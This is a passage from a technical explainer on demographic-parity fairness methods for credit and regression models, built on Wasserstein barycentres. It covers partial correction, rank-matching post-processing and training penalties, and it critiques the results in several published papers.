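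If the ratings are accurate, however, using group A's distribution for both groups overrates everyone in group B by 0.1. The data can't show which case applies, because both produce the same ratings. Zehlike and colleagues use two labels from Friedler and colleagues for these assumptions. "We're all equal" is the assumption that differences between groups come from bias, and "what you see is what you get" is the assumption that the recorded differences are real.

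### Going part of the way

A lender who finds full parity too expensive can move each score only part of the way. If t is the fraction moved, the new score is

(1 − t) × original score + t × fully adjusted score

Moving each score a fraction t of the way to the common distribution shrinks the gap between two groups at every rank to (1 − t) times its original size, so W2 shrinks by the same factor. The extra squared error is t² times that of a full move, because it grows with the square of the distance moved.

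Halving the distance between the groups therefore adds only a quarter of the error that closing it completely would add. In the 80/20 example, reducing the gap from 0.1 to 0.05 adds 0.0004 to the error. The first tenth of the full correction adds 1% of the total extra error, and the last tenth adds 19%.

Moving every score a fraction t of the way to its value under full parity adds the least squared error of any method that leaves the groups equally close, if we measure closeness as follows. For any predictor, let D be the square root of the weighted sum of the groups' squared W2 distances to their own barycentre, and let C be the square root of the predictor's extra squared error. Let D₀ be the value of D for the original scores r, so that full parity adds a squared error of D₀². We can go from the original distributions to the predictor's distributions, and from there to the predictor's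 barycentre. By the triangle inequality, D₀ is at most C + D, so C is at least D₀ − D. Moving every score a fraction t of the way gives D = (1 − t)D₀ and C = tD₀, which attains this minimum.

Chiappa and colleagues call the resulting path a geodesic, the shortest path between a group's original distribution and the barycentre. Xu and Strohmer prove that it gives the best possible trade-off when the disparity is the average W2 distance between pairs of groups. They describe the trade-off as linear, which is true of C, the square root of the extra squared error, but the extra squared error itself grows as t².

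The trade-off looks different if disparity is measured by a squared distance. *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression* (2020), by Chzhen and Schreuder, uses D², the weighted sum of squared distances to the barycentre. To reduce D² to a fraction α of its original value, the lender needs t = 1 − √α, and the mean squared change in scores is (1 − √α)² of that under full correction. Halving D² takes only about 9% of the full mean squared change, because D falls by only 29%. A promise to halve unfairness is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the measure, such as D or D².

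Zehlike and colleagues call the fraction θ and treat it as a choice between two views of the data. Setting θ to 0 means accepting the original scores, and setting it to 1 means assuming that the groups are equal. They suggest that a decision-maker could set θ just high enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

The θ needed to raise the ratio of the two groups' selection rates to 0.8 depends on the threshold. In the 80/20 example with a threshold of 0.6, the lender initially selects 50% of group A and 25% of group B. Reaching the 0.8 ratio takes a θ of 0.625, which incurs 39% of the loss at θ = 1. A threshold of 0.5 requires a θ of about 0.42, and a threshold of 0.75 requires about 0.94. If the lender sets θ to 0.625 and later raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.75, it will select 9% of group A and nobody from group B.

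Partial correction may not reduce the largest gap in selection rates. If everyone in one group scores 0.50 and everyone in an equally large group scores 0.51, moving both groups halfway to the common score of 0.505 brings them to 0.5025 and 0.5075. A threshold between these two scores still selects everyone in one group and no one in the other.

Zehlike and colleagues also allow a different θ for each group, for example to give a stronger correction to people who are disadvantaged in several ways at once. This reduces accuracy. Suppose the lender has two equally large groups and wants to halve the distance between them. Moving both halfway to the barycentre loses a quarter of the accuracy that moving both all the way would lose. Moving only one group, all the way to the barycentre, leaves the same distance but loses twice as much accuracy as moving both halfway. The lender may still prefer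 it, because the other group keeps its scores.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) applies the barycentre formula separately at each level of ability. It studies predictions that should stay the same, apart from chance, if a person's group changed but their underlying ability did not. Under the paper's causal model, this requirement is equivalent to strong parity among people of equal ability. The optimal predictor ranks a person against others in the same group with the same ability, then averages the scores at that rank across groups. The paper also explains how to choose a partial correction that keeps unfairness within a fixed limit. The method needs a way to infer ability from the recorded features, and any bias in that measure would carry over into the predictions.

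### Two slips in the published methods

Developers who implement partial correction from Chiappa and colleagues' paper should follow its text rather than its printed algorithm. The text averages quantile functions, as the shortest path under W2 requires. The algorithm averages their inverses, the distribution functions, which produces a mixture of the original distribution and the barycentre.

Suppose everyone in group A scores about 0.5 and everyone in an equally large group B scores about 0.9, so the barycentre is at about 0.7. With t = 1/2, averaging quantile functions moves group A to 0.6 and group B to 0.8. Averaging distribution functions leaves half of group A at 0.5 and moves the other half to 0.7, and it leaves half of group B at 0.9 and moves the other half to 0.7. Both methods reduce the Wasserstein distance between the groups to 0.2, but the average squared change in score is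 0.01 with quantile functions and 0.02 with distribution functions.

The two rules agree when t is 1, the value the paper uses in its main comparison of methods. They can differ in the paper's trade-off curves, which use values of t between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1. If the code followed the printed algorithm, those curves may make partial correction look worse than it is. Under W1 the difference would not matter, because both rules follow a shortest path.

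The other slip concerns the pseudo-SPDD, Jiang and colleagues' upper limit on the pairwise disparity. For k groups, it is 2(k − 1) times the sum of the groups' distances to the barycentre. They call it the tightest limit of this kind, "by the definition of the barycenter", but their barycentre minimises a sum weighted by group size, while the limit uses an unweighted sum.

This makes no difference under W1 with two groups, but it can with three. Suppose 60% of people are in a group where everyone scores 0.2, and the rest are in two groups of 20% each where everyone scores 0.8. The weighted barycentre is at 0.2, because the largest group is a majority. The groups' distances to it add up to 1.2, which gives a limit of 4.8. If the common distribution were at 0.8 instead, the distances would add up to 0.6 and the limit would be 2.4, which equals the true pairwise sum.

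Chiappa and colleagues make the same mistake with squared W2 distances, where it matters even for two groups if their sizes differ. The limit in both papers is still valid because it holds for any common distribution, and the reported disparities are computed directly from the pairwise distances. The limit is tightest when it is computed with a barycentre that gives every group the same weight.

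## Adjusting the scores of a finished model

A lender that has bought a model from a vendor usually can't retrain it, but it can adjust the model's scores, which researchers call post-processing. The lender needs only those scores and each applicant's group to achieve strong demographic parity.

### Matching ranks

The target is the W2 barycentre, the common distribution that adds the least squared error. Each applicant's new score is the average of the groups' scores at the applicant's rank within their own group, weighted by group size.

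Suppose that group 1 makes up 60% of applicants and group 2 makes up 40%, and that the lender has five scores from each.

| Rank in group | Group 1 | Group 2 | Adjusted score in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Fourth | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Highest | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The lowest adjusted score, for example, is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.22. At a threshold of 0.5, the lender originally selects 40% of group 1 and 20% of group 2. After the adjustment it selects 40% of each, and the rates also match at every other threshold.

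Two applicants with the same raw score can get different adjusted scores. A raw 0.40 becomes 0.32 in group 1, where it is the second-lowest score, but 0.46 in group 2, where it is the middle one. The adjustment can also lower scores in the group with the lower average. Group 2's best score drops from 0.80 to 0.74 because group 1's best score is only 0.70.

The adjustment keeps the model's ranking within each group, so Chzhen and colleagues warn that if that ranking is poor, the adjusted scores may be unfair to individuals even though the groups' distributions match.

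### The algorithm

In practice the lender has to estimate the groups' distributions from a sample. Chzhen and colleagues write the adjusted score of a person with features x in group s as

ĝ(x, s) = Σ p̂_k Q̂_k(F̂_s(f̂(x, s) + ε)), with the sum over all groups k

Here f̂ is the finished model, ε is a tiny random number, and p̂, Q̂ and F̂ are estimates of the groups' shares, quantile functions and distribution functions. The algorithm has six steps.

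1. Collect a sample of people from each group and score them with the model. Their outcomes are not needed.
2. Split each group's sample into two halves, one for finding ranks and one for reading off scores.
3. Add a separate random number between −σ and σ to every score. Chzhen and colleagues suggest a σ of about 0.00001.
4. Sort each half.
5. When a new applicant arrives, compute their score, add a random number to it in the same way, and find the share of their own group's ranking half that scores at or below it.
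6. Read off the score at that rank in every group's other half, and average these scores with the groups' shares as weights.

If the five scores in the table served as both halves for each group, a new applicant from group 2 with a raw score of 0.45 would score at or above three of the five people in that group, so their rank would be 0.6 and their adjusted score 0.46. Anyone in group 2 with a raw score from 0.40 to just below 0.50 would get the same result, but with thousands of people in each list these steps become very small.

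The lender does the first four steps once. Adjusting each new applicant's score then takes one search through a sorted list. The method doesn't need outcomes, which is an advantage in lending because a lender can score everyone who applies but learns whether people repay only if it lends to them.

Developers should implement the formula rather than copy the printed pseudocode, which looks up a position just outside the sorted list for an applicant at one extreme of the scale. The formula gives that applicant the highest or lowest score on the list.

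### Tied scores

Without the random numbers, exact parity can require scores that are useless to the lender. Suppose the model is a decision tree that gives everyone a score of either 0.3 or 0.7. In group 1, 60% of people get 0.3, and in group 2, 50% do. A fixed rule that uses only the score and the group must give the same new score to everyone in a group who had the same original score. It can split group 1 only 60 to 40 and group 2 only 50 to 50, unless it gives everyone in a group the same score. The two groups can therefore have the same distribution only if everyone in both groups gets the same score, which gives the lender no way to distinguish between applicants.

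Breaking the ties at random solves the problem. At ranks between 0.5 and 0.6, group 1 has a score of 0.3 and group 2 has 0.7, so the adjusted score is 0.46. A randomly chosen sixth of the low scorers in group 1 move up to 0.46, and a randomly chosen fifth of the high scorers in group 2 move down to it. Everyone else keeps their score, and the two groups' distributions match.

Adding a random number of at most 0.00001 barely changes anyone's raw score, but it can move a person from the bottom of a large tied block to the top. Two identical applicants may then get quite different adjusted scores, and so may one person who applies twice. A lender can avoid the problem for repeat applicants by drawing each person's random number once and storing it.

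The theory in Chzhen and colleagues' NeurIPS paper requires only that σ shrink as the samples grow. In practice, σ should be less than half the smallest difference between scores whose order matters, so that the noise can never reverse that order.

### How close the groups end up

The algorithm's guarantees hold for any model and any distribution of applicants, as long as new applicants come from the same population as the sample.

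Suppose the ranking half for a group contains n people. A new applicant from that group is a random draw from the same population, so they are equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 places in the sorted list. The added noise rules out ties, so this is true however good or bad the model is. If the groups' samples are the same size, applicants from every group have the same chance of each rank, and therefore of each adjusted score. Parity is then exact when averaged over all the samples the lender might have drawn. For samples of different sizes, Chzhen and colleagues show that the gap in selection rates is at most 2/(N + 2) at any threshold, where N is the size of the smaller sample before the split.

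But a lender draws only one sample, and its errors affect every later applicant. If the ranking half for group 2 happens to contain too many low scorers, new applicants from group 2 will rank too high. Chzhen and colleagues therefore also bound the largest gap in selection rates, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, for the sample actually drawn:

expected largest gap ≤ 6/√(N + 1)

With 10,000 people in the smaller sample, the limit is 0.06. With 400, it is 0.30, which is too weak to be of much use.

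The published proof leads to a constant of about 7.1, because the ranking list contains only half of the sample. The bound of 6 is still correct, and a shorter argument improves it when the samples are equally large. The gap between two groups at any threshold is the difference between the true ranks of two people who hold the same place in their groups' lists. This difference is at most the sum of the largest errors in the two estimated distribution functions. Each of these errors averages at most √(π/N), so the expected gap is at most 2√(π/N), or about 3.5/√N. For large samples, the expected gap is about 1.7/√N, which is 0.017 with 10,000 people and 0.087 with 400.

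Parity depends only on the ranks. Everyone with the same rank gets the same adjusted score, so errors in the groups' shares or in the lists from step 6 shift the common distribution without creating a gap between groups. The split into halves keeps these lists independent of the ranks, which the proof of exact average parity requires. A lender that cares only about the gap for its one sample can use everyone for both the lists and the ranks, which reduces the expected gap to about 1.2/√N.

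Guaranteeing accuracy requires stronger assumptions. Chzhen and colleagues show that the average difference between the algorithm's scores and the best possible fair scores is bounded by the error of the original model and by terms that shrink with the square root of the sample sizes. The proof assumes that each group's score density has an upper limit and a lower limit above zero throughout its range. A referee called this assumption too strong, and Chzhen and colleagues expect that only the upper limit is needed.

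*Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) also supports fitting the best ordinary regression first and then moving its predictions to the barycentre. It finds that this approach achieves the best possible worst-case error, and that fitting the regression often contributes more to the error than estimating the adjustment. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) studies a wider class of losses than squared error, for which the score must capture everything the features reveal about the distribution of outcomes, not only the average.

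### Results on five datasets

Chzhen and colleagues tested the algorithm on five datasets:

- CRIME: violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities, grouped by the Black share of their population;
- LAW: the grade averages of 20,649 law students, white and non-white;
- NLSY: the grade averages of young Americans in a national survey, grouped by race;
- STUD: the final grades of 649 Portuguese secondary school students, by gender;
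- UNIV: the first-semester grades of 5,000 students at the University of Genoa, by gender.

They trained each model on 70% of the data, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over 30 random splits. To choose each model's settings, they shortlisted the combinations with an error within 10% of the lowest and picked the one with the smallest gap between groups. The table gives the mean squared error, followed by the largest gap in selection rates, for random forests (models that average the predictions of many decision trees). The middle column shows the method of Agarwal and colleagues, which imposes parity at a grid of thresholds during training.

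| Dataset | Unadjusted | Agarwal and colleagues | Rank matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRIME | 0.020, 0.45 | 0.029, 0.13 | 0.033, 0.08 |
| LAW | 0.046, 0.11 | 0.050, 0.04 | 0.064, 0.02 |
| NLSY | 0.055, 0.55 | 0.065, 0.07 | 0.070, 0.03 |
| STUD | 3.59, 0.45 | 3.87, 0.07 | 4.18, 0.02 |
| UNIV | 1.31, 0.10 | 1.40, 0.02 | 1.49, 0.01 |

Rank matching gives the smallest gap on every dataset and also the largest error of the three methods. The same trade-off appears with linear models. On NLSY, the error rises from 0.153 to 0.203 while the gap falls from 0.73 to 0.09.

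Chzhen and colleagues argue that the gain in fairness outweighs the loss of accuracy, since the gap falls by about 53% on average compared with Agarwal and colleagues' method while the error rises by about 12%. One referee replied that what matters is whether another method could reach the same gap with a smaller error, not how these percentages compare. The table doesn't show this, because it gives one setting per method, while several competing methods can trade accuracy against parity. Three of the four referees asked for such a comparison or for a way to relax the criterion. The criterion can now be relaxed by moving scores only part of the way to the barycentre.

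Some of the reported gaps are also too small to be ordinary test results. The STUD test set has about 195 students. Even if their scores satisfied parity exactly and the genders were equally common, chance would produce an average gap of about 0.12, but the reported gap is 0.02. For UNIV, chance would produce a gap of about 0.045, and the reported gap is 0.01. Some competing methods also fall below these levels, so the cause is probably how the experiment measured the gap, not rank matching itself. The CRIME result is more believable, because its measured gap of 0.08 is close to the 0.07 or so that chance would produce under exact parity.

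The increase in squared error on LAW is also surprising. The theorem on the error added by parity implies that the adjustment needs to add only p_A p_B W2². A rise of 0.018 would require a squared W2 distance of at least 0.072, equivalent to moving about 7% of one group the whole length of the scale. That is hard to reconcile with grade predictions whose selection rates never differ by more than 11 percentage points between the groups. Part of the rise may come from how the experiment chose the models' settings, or from errors in the original model.

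### When there is only one decision

A lender that will only ever use one threshold might expect to pay extra for equality at all the others.

*Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures* (Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen, 2023) proves that there is no such extra loss if the lender wants the most accurate decisions. Among all yes-or-no rules that select the same share of each group, the one with the fewest errors is to take the most accurate scores that satisfy strong parity and select everyone with a score of at least one half. The main version of the theorem assumes that each group's true chances of a good outcome are spread continuously over an interval.

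Building the best rule from the top down shows why. Whatever share the lender selects, it should take the people most likely to repay in each group. Demographic parity requires it to go equally far down every group's ranking. Going slightly past rank u admits people from each group k in proportion to the group's size, p_k, and each has a chance Q_k(u) of repaying, so the share of them who will repay is Σ p_k Q_k(u). Admitting them reduces the number of errors as long as this share is above one half. This share is also the adjusted score at rank u, so the lender should stop where the adjusted score falls to one half.

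In the five-score example, suppose the raw scores are people's true chances of repaying. The fourth-ranked people in the two groups have chances of 0.60 and 0.50. The weighted average is 0.56, so the lender admits them. It rejects the middle-ranked people because their weighted average is 0.46.

The lender could make the same decisions without adjusting any scores by using a slightly lower threshold for group 2. Gaucher and colleagues confirm that the best rule under demographic parity always amounts to a separate threshold for each group. With adjusted scores, the lender needs only one threshold, and the selection rates stay equal if the lender later moves it.

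By the same reasoning, a lender that breaks even only when at least 80% of borrowers repay should use the same adjusted scores with a threshold of 0.8. Gaucher and colleagues extend the theorem to several other performance measures, for which only the threshold changes. One is the F-score, which is high when a model finds most of the good cases without including many bad ones. In the five-score example, the F-score is highest with a threshold of about 0.33, which selects the top three people in each group.

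Gaucher and colleagues also calculate how much accuracy the parity requirement costs. If r is a person's true chance of a good outcome and f is their adjusted score, the share of wrong decisions rises by

E|r − 1/2| − E|f − 1/2|

where E is the average over everyone. In the five-score example both averages are 0.16, so parity costs nothing. The only changed decision concerns the person in group 2 with a score of 0.50, for whom yes and no are equally likely to be wrong. In general the cost is at most the square root of the extra squared error. That limit can be far too high. In the example it is about 0.07.

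### More outcomes and other criteria

Rank matching needs a single score per person. A model that predicts which of five income bands someone belongs to gives five probabilities, which have no natural order for ranking people. Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, handle this case by moving each person's list of probabilities to a definite answer. They choose the plan that moves the probabilities least in total while giving every group the same share of each answer, or shares that differ by at most a chosen tolerance. This equalises the final decisions but not the distributions of the probabilities behind them, so it is a version of ordinary rather than strong demographic parity.

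The theorem by Xian and colleagues covers any number of groups and answers. If the original probabilities are correct, the resulting rule makes the fewest errors possible under the requirement. If they are wrong, the extra errors are limited by how far the probabilities are from the truth. Xian and colleagues also add noise to break ties, and show that this reduces accuracy by no more than the average size of the noise.

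Xian and colleagues tested the method on census data, crime data and short biographies from which a model predicts people's occupations. When data were plentiful, the method controlled the gap almost exactly. But with five racial groups and five income bands, a gap remained even when the tolerance was zero. They suspect the main reason is too little data from the smaller groups.

In *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold*, Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues (2022) keep the single score but aim at other kinds of equality, such as equal true positive rates, where people who would repay have the same chance of selection in every group. They move each score a fraction λ of the way to its fully adjusted value and choose the λ that minimizes the gap between groups, averaged over all thresholds. Choosing λ requires data with known outcomes. They prove that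 the average gap is a convex function of λ, so a simple search can find the best value.

On census data about income, with groups defined by race, the best λ for equalizing true positive rates was about 0.73. It reduced the average gap from 0.219 to 0.025 and the gap at the worst threshold from 0.430 to 0.068. The model's ability to rank high earners above others declined only slightly. The method did less well with groups defined by sex and a measure that combines two kinds of error, reducing the gap only from 0.035 to 0.032. The full correction of Jiang and colleagues, which adjusts scores all the way to strong parity, made these error rates less equal, increasing the gap to 0.047.

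Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues incorrectly say that the W2 barycentre reaches parity with the smallest average absolute change in scores. The W1 barycentre does that, and when two groups differ in size, it is the larger group's distribution. In the five-score example, giving group 2 the scores of group 1 changes scores by 0.056 on average, compared with 0.067 for the W2 barycentre.

### What goes wrong after deployment

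Small groups are the most common difficulty. If a group has 50 people in the sample, the limit of 6/√(N + 1) is 0.84, which guarantees almost nothing. Even if the other group's distribution is known perfectly, ranking new applicants against 25 of the 50 leaves an expected largest gap of about 0.17. Using all 50 for the ranks reduces the gap to about 0.12.

Dividing people more finely makes their ranks harder to estimate. The method of Generali Lince and colleagues matches ranks among people of similar ability by sorting ability into intervals and estimating a separate distribution for each group in each interval. Narrow intervals contain too few people to estimate ranks well, but widening them mixes people of different ability.

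Drift is harder to notice because the adjustment still produces plausible scores. Suppose that after the lender stores its lists, better applicants start to come from group 2, and the group's five raw scores all rise by 0.1. When the lender compares these scores with the old list, the new applicants get adjusted scores of 0.32, 0.32, 0.56, 0.56 and 0.74. At a threshold of 0.5, the lender now selects 60% of group 2 and 40% of group 1.

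To detect this, the lender can check the ranks of recent applicants. If nothing has changed, about a tenth of each group's applicants should fall into each tenth of its ranks. Collecting new lists restores parity, though an applicant's score then depends on who else has applied recently. A change in the groups' relative sizes does less harm, because the common distribution becomes out of date but the groups' score distributions stay equal. The sample must also represent the people the lender will score. Lists built from past borrowers will not give parity among applicants, because the lender has already rejected the people with the lowest scores.

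Wrong group labels are the hardest problem to detect, because an audit that uses the same labels will miss it. Suppose two groups are equally large, everyone in the first scores about 0.9, everyone in the second scores about 0.1, and a tenth of each group is recorded as belonging to the other. Rank matching then gives both recorded groups the same distribution, with 10% of scores near 0.1, 80% near 0.5 and 10% near 0.9. But everyone who ends up near 0.9 truly belongs to the first group. At a threshold of 0.7, the lender selects 20% of that group and nobody from the second, although according to its records it selects 10% of each.

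A person's adjusted score also depends on their group label, so they may have a reason to misreport it. In the five-score example, someone with a raw score of 0.40 gains 0.14 by being recorded in group 2. Someone with a raw score of 0.70 does better in group 1, where the adjusted score is 0.74 instead of 0.56.

Labels can be accurate but too coarse. *Parametric Fairness with Statistical Guarantees* (Hu, Ratz and Charpentier, 2023) adjusted a model that predicts public health insurance coverage, using labels that recorded only whether each person earned less than $45,000. The gap between those two groups fell from 0.586 to 0.016. For people earning less than $15,000, whom the labels didn't identify separately, the gap fell only from 0.328 to 0.213.

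Hu and colleagues reduced the second gap further, to 0.120, by replacing the barycentre with a similar distribution of a standard shape. Part of this reduction may come from a change of scale, which can reduce the distance between groups without changing anyone's rank.

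## Training a model towards equal distributions

A lender has to know every new applicant's group to adjust the scores of a finished model. If it trains its own model, it can instead use the group labels of past applicants and add a penalty to the training objective. The penalty grows with the distance between the groups' score distributions.

### The penalty and its gradient

Jiang and colleagues apply this idea to logistic regression, which multiplies each of an applicant's features by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Ordinary training looks for the coefficients with the lowest logistic loss, a measure of error that counts confident mistakes heavily. With the penalty, the quantity to minimise becomes

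α × logistic loss + (1 − α) × β × Σ W1(scores of group s, barycentre)

where the sum runs over the groups s. A smaller α or a larger β puts more weight on parity.

The sum gives every group equal weight, whatever its size. A group of 100 people can therefore influence the coefficients as much as a group of 10,000, with each member of the smaller group having a hundred times as much influence.

Group A from earlier sections has scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and group B has scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. One of their W1 barycentres has scores of 0.15, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.85. A single training step then works as follows.

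1. Sort each group's scores and match them by rank with the barycentre's. The lowest scores in both groups, 0.2 and 0.1, get 0.15 as their partner.
2. Treat this matching as fixed. A small enough change in the coefficients leaves everyone's rank the same, so the best matching doesn't change either.
3. Find the direction that brings each score closer to its partner. In group A, 0.2 should fall and 0.8 should rise. In group B, 0.1 should rise and 0.9 should fall. The middle scores already match.
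4. Convert these directions into changes of the coefficients. When a coefficient rises slightly, an applicant's score s changes in proportion to s(1 − s) times the feature's value. Add up these effects over all applicants, combine them with the gradient of the logistic loss, and move each coefficient a little in the direction that lowers the total.

The model then scores everyone again and the next step begins. Changing a coefficient affects everyone with that feature, so the lender can't change just one person's score. Training can therefore change the order of people within a group, which rank matching never does.

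With a W1 penalty, the gradient on a score is the same size whether the score is 0.01 or 0.4 away from its match in the other group. A squared W2 penalty makes the gradient proportional to that distance.

Sorting N scores takes roughly N log N operations, and computing the rest of the penalty takes one pass through the sorted lists. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a step took about 0.02 seconds, so the maximum of 80,000 steps would take less than half an hour. They computed the barycentre only once, from the scores of an ordinary logistic regression that also supplied the starting coefficients. Updating it frequently would also take little computation with the weighted-median formula for the W1 barycentre.

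Jiang and colleagues also prove that when the groups are large, distances that are small in the training data stay small for new people. With two groups, their condition requires about 112,000 people in each to guarantee with 95% confidence that the weighted sum of distances is at most 0.05 larger for new people than in the training data. The proof also assumes that the model is chosen independently of the training data, but training fits the coefficients to that data. A lender should therefore measure the disparity again on people who were not used in training.

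In a second version, Jiang and colleagues leave group membership out of the model's features. Training still uses group labels to compute the penalty, but the finished model scores new applicants without them.

### Neural networks and blurred matching

A neural network usually trains on small random batches of data. A batch of 50 people is too small to compare two distributions. With 25 people from each group and evenly spread scores, chance alone produces a W1 of about 0.09 even when both groups have the same underlying distribution. This noise shrinks when scores bunch together, so minimising W1 within each batch would squeeze everyone's scores towards each other.

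In *Tackling Algorithmic Bias in Neural-Network Classifiers using Wasserstein-2 Regularization*, Risser, Vincenot and Loubes (2019) avoid the problem by estimating the groups' distribution functions before each batch, from the whole training set or a large random part of it. They find each batch member's rank within their own group and look up the score at that rank in the other group. The gradient of the squared W2 distance then moves the two scores closer together, so the method doesn't need a barycentre.

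Risser and colleagues showed in one experiment how the penalty can correct for biased records. They trained a network to classify handwritten digits as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). They turned a random half of the images upside down to create two groups, then labelled 65% of the upside-down sevens in the training set as low. On correctly labelled test images, the penalty raised the ratio of the groups' selection rates from 0.86 to 0.96. In the upside-down group, the share of high digits classified correctly rose from 83% to 91%. Overall accuracy rose by one point in that group and fell by one point in the other. Parity helped because the true mix of digits was the same in both groups.

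On census data in which men and women have different recorded incomes, the ratio rose from 0.37 to 0.68 and accuracy fell from 82% to 78%. Only 24% of people in these data earn more than $50,000, so a rule that always predicts an income of $50,000 or less is right 76% of the time. The network's advantage over that rule shrank to about a third of its original size.

Heavy penalties can also make training unreliable. When Risser and colleagues trained networks on photographs of celebrities and raised the penalty's weight past a certain point, some runs were fair but inaccurate, and others were both unfair and inaccurate.

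Sorting no longer finds the best matching when a model has several outputs or when the cost of a move isn't a simple distance. Chiappa and colleagues handle these cases by adding an entropy term to the transport problem, which favours couplings that spread each person's share over several partners. The Sinkhorn algorithm then finds the best coupling quickly by rescaling the rows and columns of the table in turn until they have the right totals. The gradient has the same form as before, except that each score is now pulled towards several partners in proportion to their shares. This spreading gives even two identical distributions a positive transport cost. The cost falls if the scores bunch together, so a large entropy term can shrink the differences between people's scores.

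### Four tests of the penalty

Jiang and colleagues tested their methods on four public datasets:

- Adult: whether each of 48,842 people earns more than $50,000, with four groups by race and sex;
- German Credit: whether each of 1,000 loan applicants is a good risk, with two groups divided at age 30;
- Bank Marketing: whether each of 41,188 customers takes out a term deposit, with five age bands;
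- Communities and Crime: whether each of 1,994 communities has a crime rate above the 70th percentile, with eight groups based on whether the share of each of four races is above or below the median.

The table gives the error rate at a threshold of 0.5, followed by the pairwise disparity, which is the sum of the W1 distances between groups. The "shift" column shows the baseline that adds a constant to each group's scores to equalise selection rates at 0.5. The last column gives the approximate error rate of always predicting the more common class.

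| Dataset | Ordinary model | Shift | Penalty | Penalty, no group feature | Rank matching | Commoner class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.142, 0.806 | 0.165, 1.058 | 0.199, 0.044 | 0.230, 0.023 | 0.174, 0.042 | 0.24 |
| German Credit | 0.248, 0.103 | 0.248, 0.045 | 0.306, 0.003 | 0.306, 0.010 | 0.258, 0.023 | 0.30 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.094, 0.610 | 0.097, 1.057 | 0.114, 0.050 | 0.114, 0.018 | 0.100, 0.062 | 0.11 |
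| Communities and Crime | 0.116, 7.649 | 0.321, 2.679 | 0.313, 0.039 | 0.313, 0.051 | 0.321, 0.680 | 0.30 |

The definition of the pairwise disparity counts each pair of groups twice, but the published figures seem to count each pair once. With two groups, the sum of each group's distance from the pooled distribution equals the W1 distance between the two groups, and for German Credit that sum nearly always matches the reported disparity. If the figures do count each pair once, the average distance between two groups on Adult falls from 0.134 to 0.007 with either the penalty or rank matching.

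The results on the Adult dataset are the best evidence for the penalty. It removes about 95% of the disparity, and the model still makes fewer errors than the trivial rule. Rank matching does the same with a smaller loss of accuracy. The ordinary model beats the trivial rule by about 10 percentage points, rank matching by nearly 7, the penalised model by 4, and the penalised model without the group feature by only 1.

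### When everyone gets nearly the same score

On the other three datasets, the penalised models make about as many errors as the trivial rule. On German Credit and Communities and Crime, they also have no disparity at the threshold of 0.5. With eight groups of communities, exactly equal selection rates are very unlikely unless every community gets the same decision.

A model that gives everyone the same score satisfies strong parity, and the small disparities suggest that this is close to what happened. The German Credit test set has 330 people. If their scores were spread evenly over the whole scale, chance would produce an average W1 of at least 0.034 between the two age groups, even under exact parity. The reported distance is 0.003, and sampling noise shrinks in proportion to the spread, so the scores probably cover no more than about a tenth of the scale. On Communities and Crime, the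 average distance per pair is only 0.0014.

The result on Bank Marketing is less clear. Few customers take out a deposit, so even a good model scores most customers below 0.5. The penalised model may still rank customers usefully below that threshold. Its average distance per pair, 0.005, is similar to that of rank matching.

The study also reports the error rate averaged over 100 thresholds, but this measure hides the problem. An applicant who repays and has a score of s is misclassified at every threshold above s, or a share 1 − s of the thresholds. For an applicant who defaults, the share is s. The average error therefore equals the average absolute difference between score and outcome, where repayment is 1 and default is 0. If 70% of applicants repay, giving everyone a score of 1 has an average error of 0.30, while giving everyone the true rate of 0.7 has an average error of 0.42. Extreme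 scores can thus lower the average error even when they carry no information. On German Credit, both penalised models have a lower average error (0.311 and 0.309) than the ordinary model (0.319).

Jiang and colleagues' choice of settings probably contributed. For each method they picked the settings with the lowest pairwise disparity, and the options for the penalty included an α of 0, which removes the outcomes from the objective. Training can get stuck at a constant score, even though the penalty there is above zero because the fixed barycentre has some spread. If a large step pushes every score close to 0 or 1, then s(1 − s) is almost zero, and the penalty can hardly move the scores back. Choosing the run with the lowest disparity would favour runs that failed in this way.

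The baselines also have problems. The shift should equalise selection rates at a threshold of 0.5, but on Adult it leaves a total gap of 0.327 there, against 0.413 for the ordinary model. Rank matching leaves a gap of 0.013 for the same people, so chance can't explain the difference, and the shift evidently did not work as described. Two other baselines require equal selection rates during training, one at a single threshold and the other at 21. Jiang and colleagues trained them for 50 steps, compared with a maximum of 80,000 for the penalty. On Adult, the baseline with 21 thresholds had a larger disparity (0.203) than the one with a single threshold (0.166).

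A developer can guard against constant scores by setting a tolerance for the disparity in advance and choosing the most accurate model within that tolerance. The developer should also report the error of the best constant score and check how well the model ranks people within each group.

### Regression

Chiappa and colleagues compared a W2 penalty with rank matching on three regression tasks. The table gives the mean squared error and then the largest gap between two groups' distribution functions, averaged over all pairs of groups.

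| Dataset | Groups | Ordinary regression | Rank matching | W2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of young Americans | 4 | 1.210, 0.33 | 1.374, 0.05 | 1.407, 0.06 |
| Communities and Crime | 8 | 0.020, 0.41 | 0.063, 0.07 | 0.073, 0.07 |
| Law school | 4 | 0.059, 0.29 | 0.211, 0.03 | 0.202, 0.08 |

The penalty is more accurate than rank matching only on the law school data, where it also leaves a gap more than twice as large.

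The errors on Communities and Crime are too high for either method to be useful. The crime rates run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.23, so predicting the average rate for every community gives a mean squared error of about 0.054. This constant prediction is equal across groups and more accurate than both methods. A competing method whose predictions had moved closer together had an error of 0.053.

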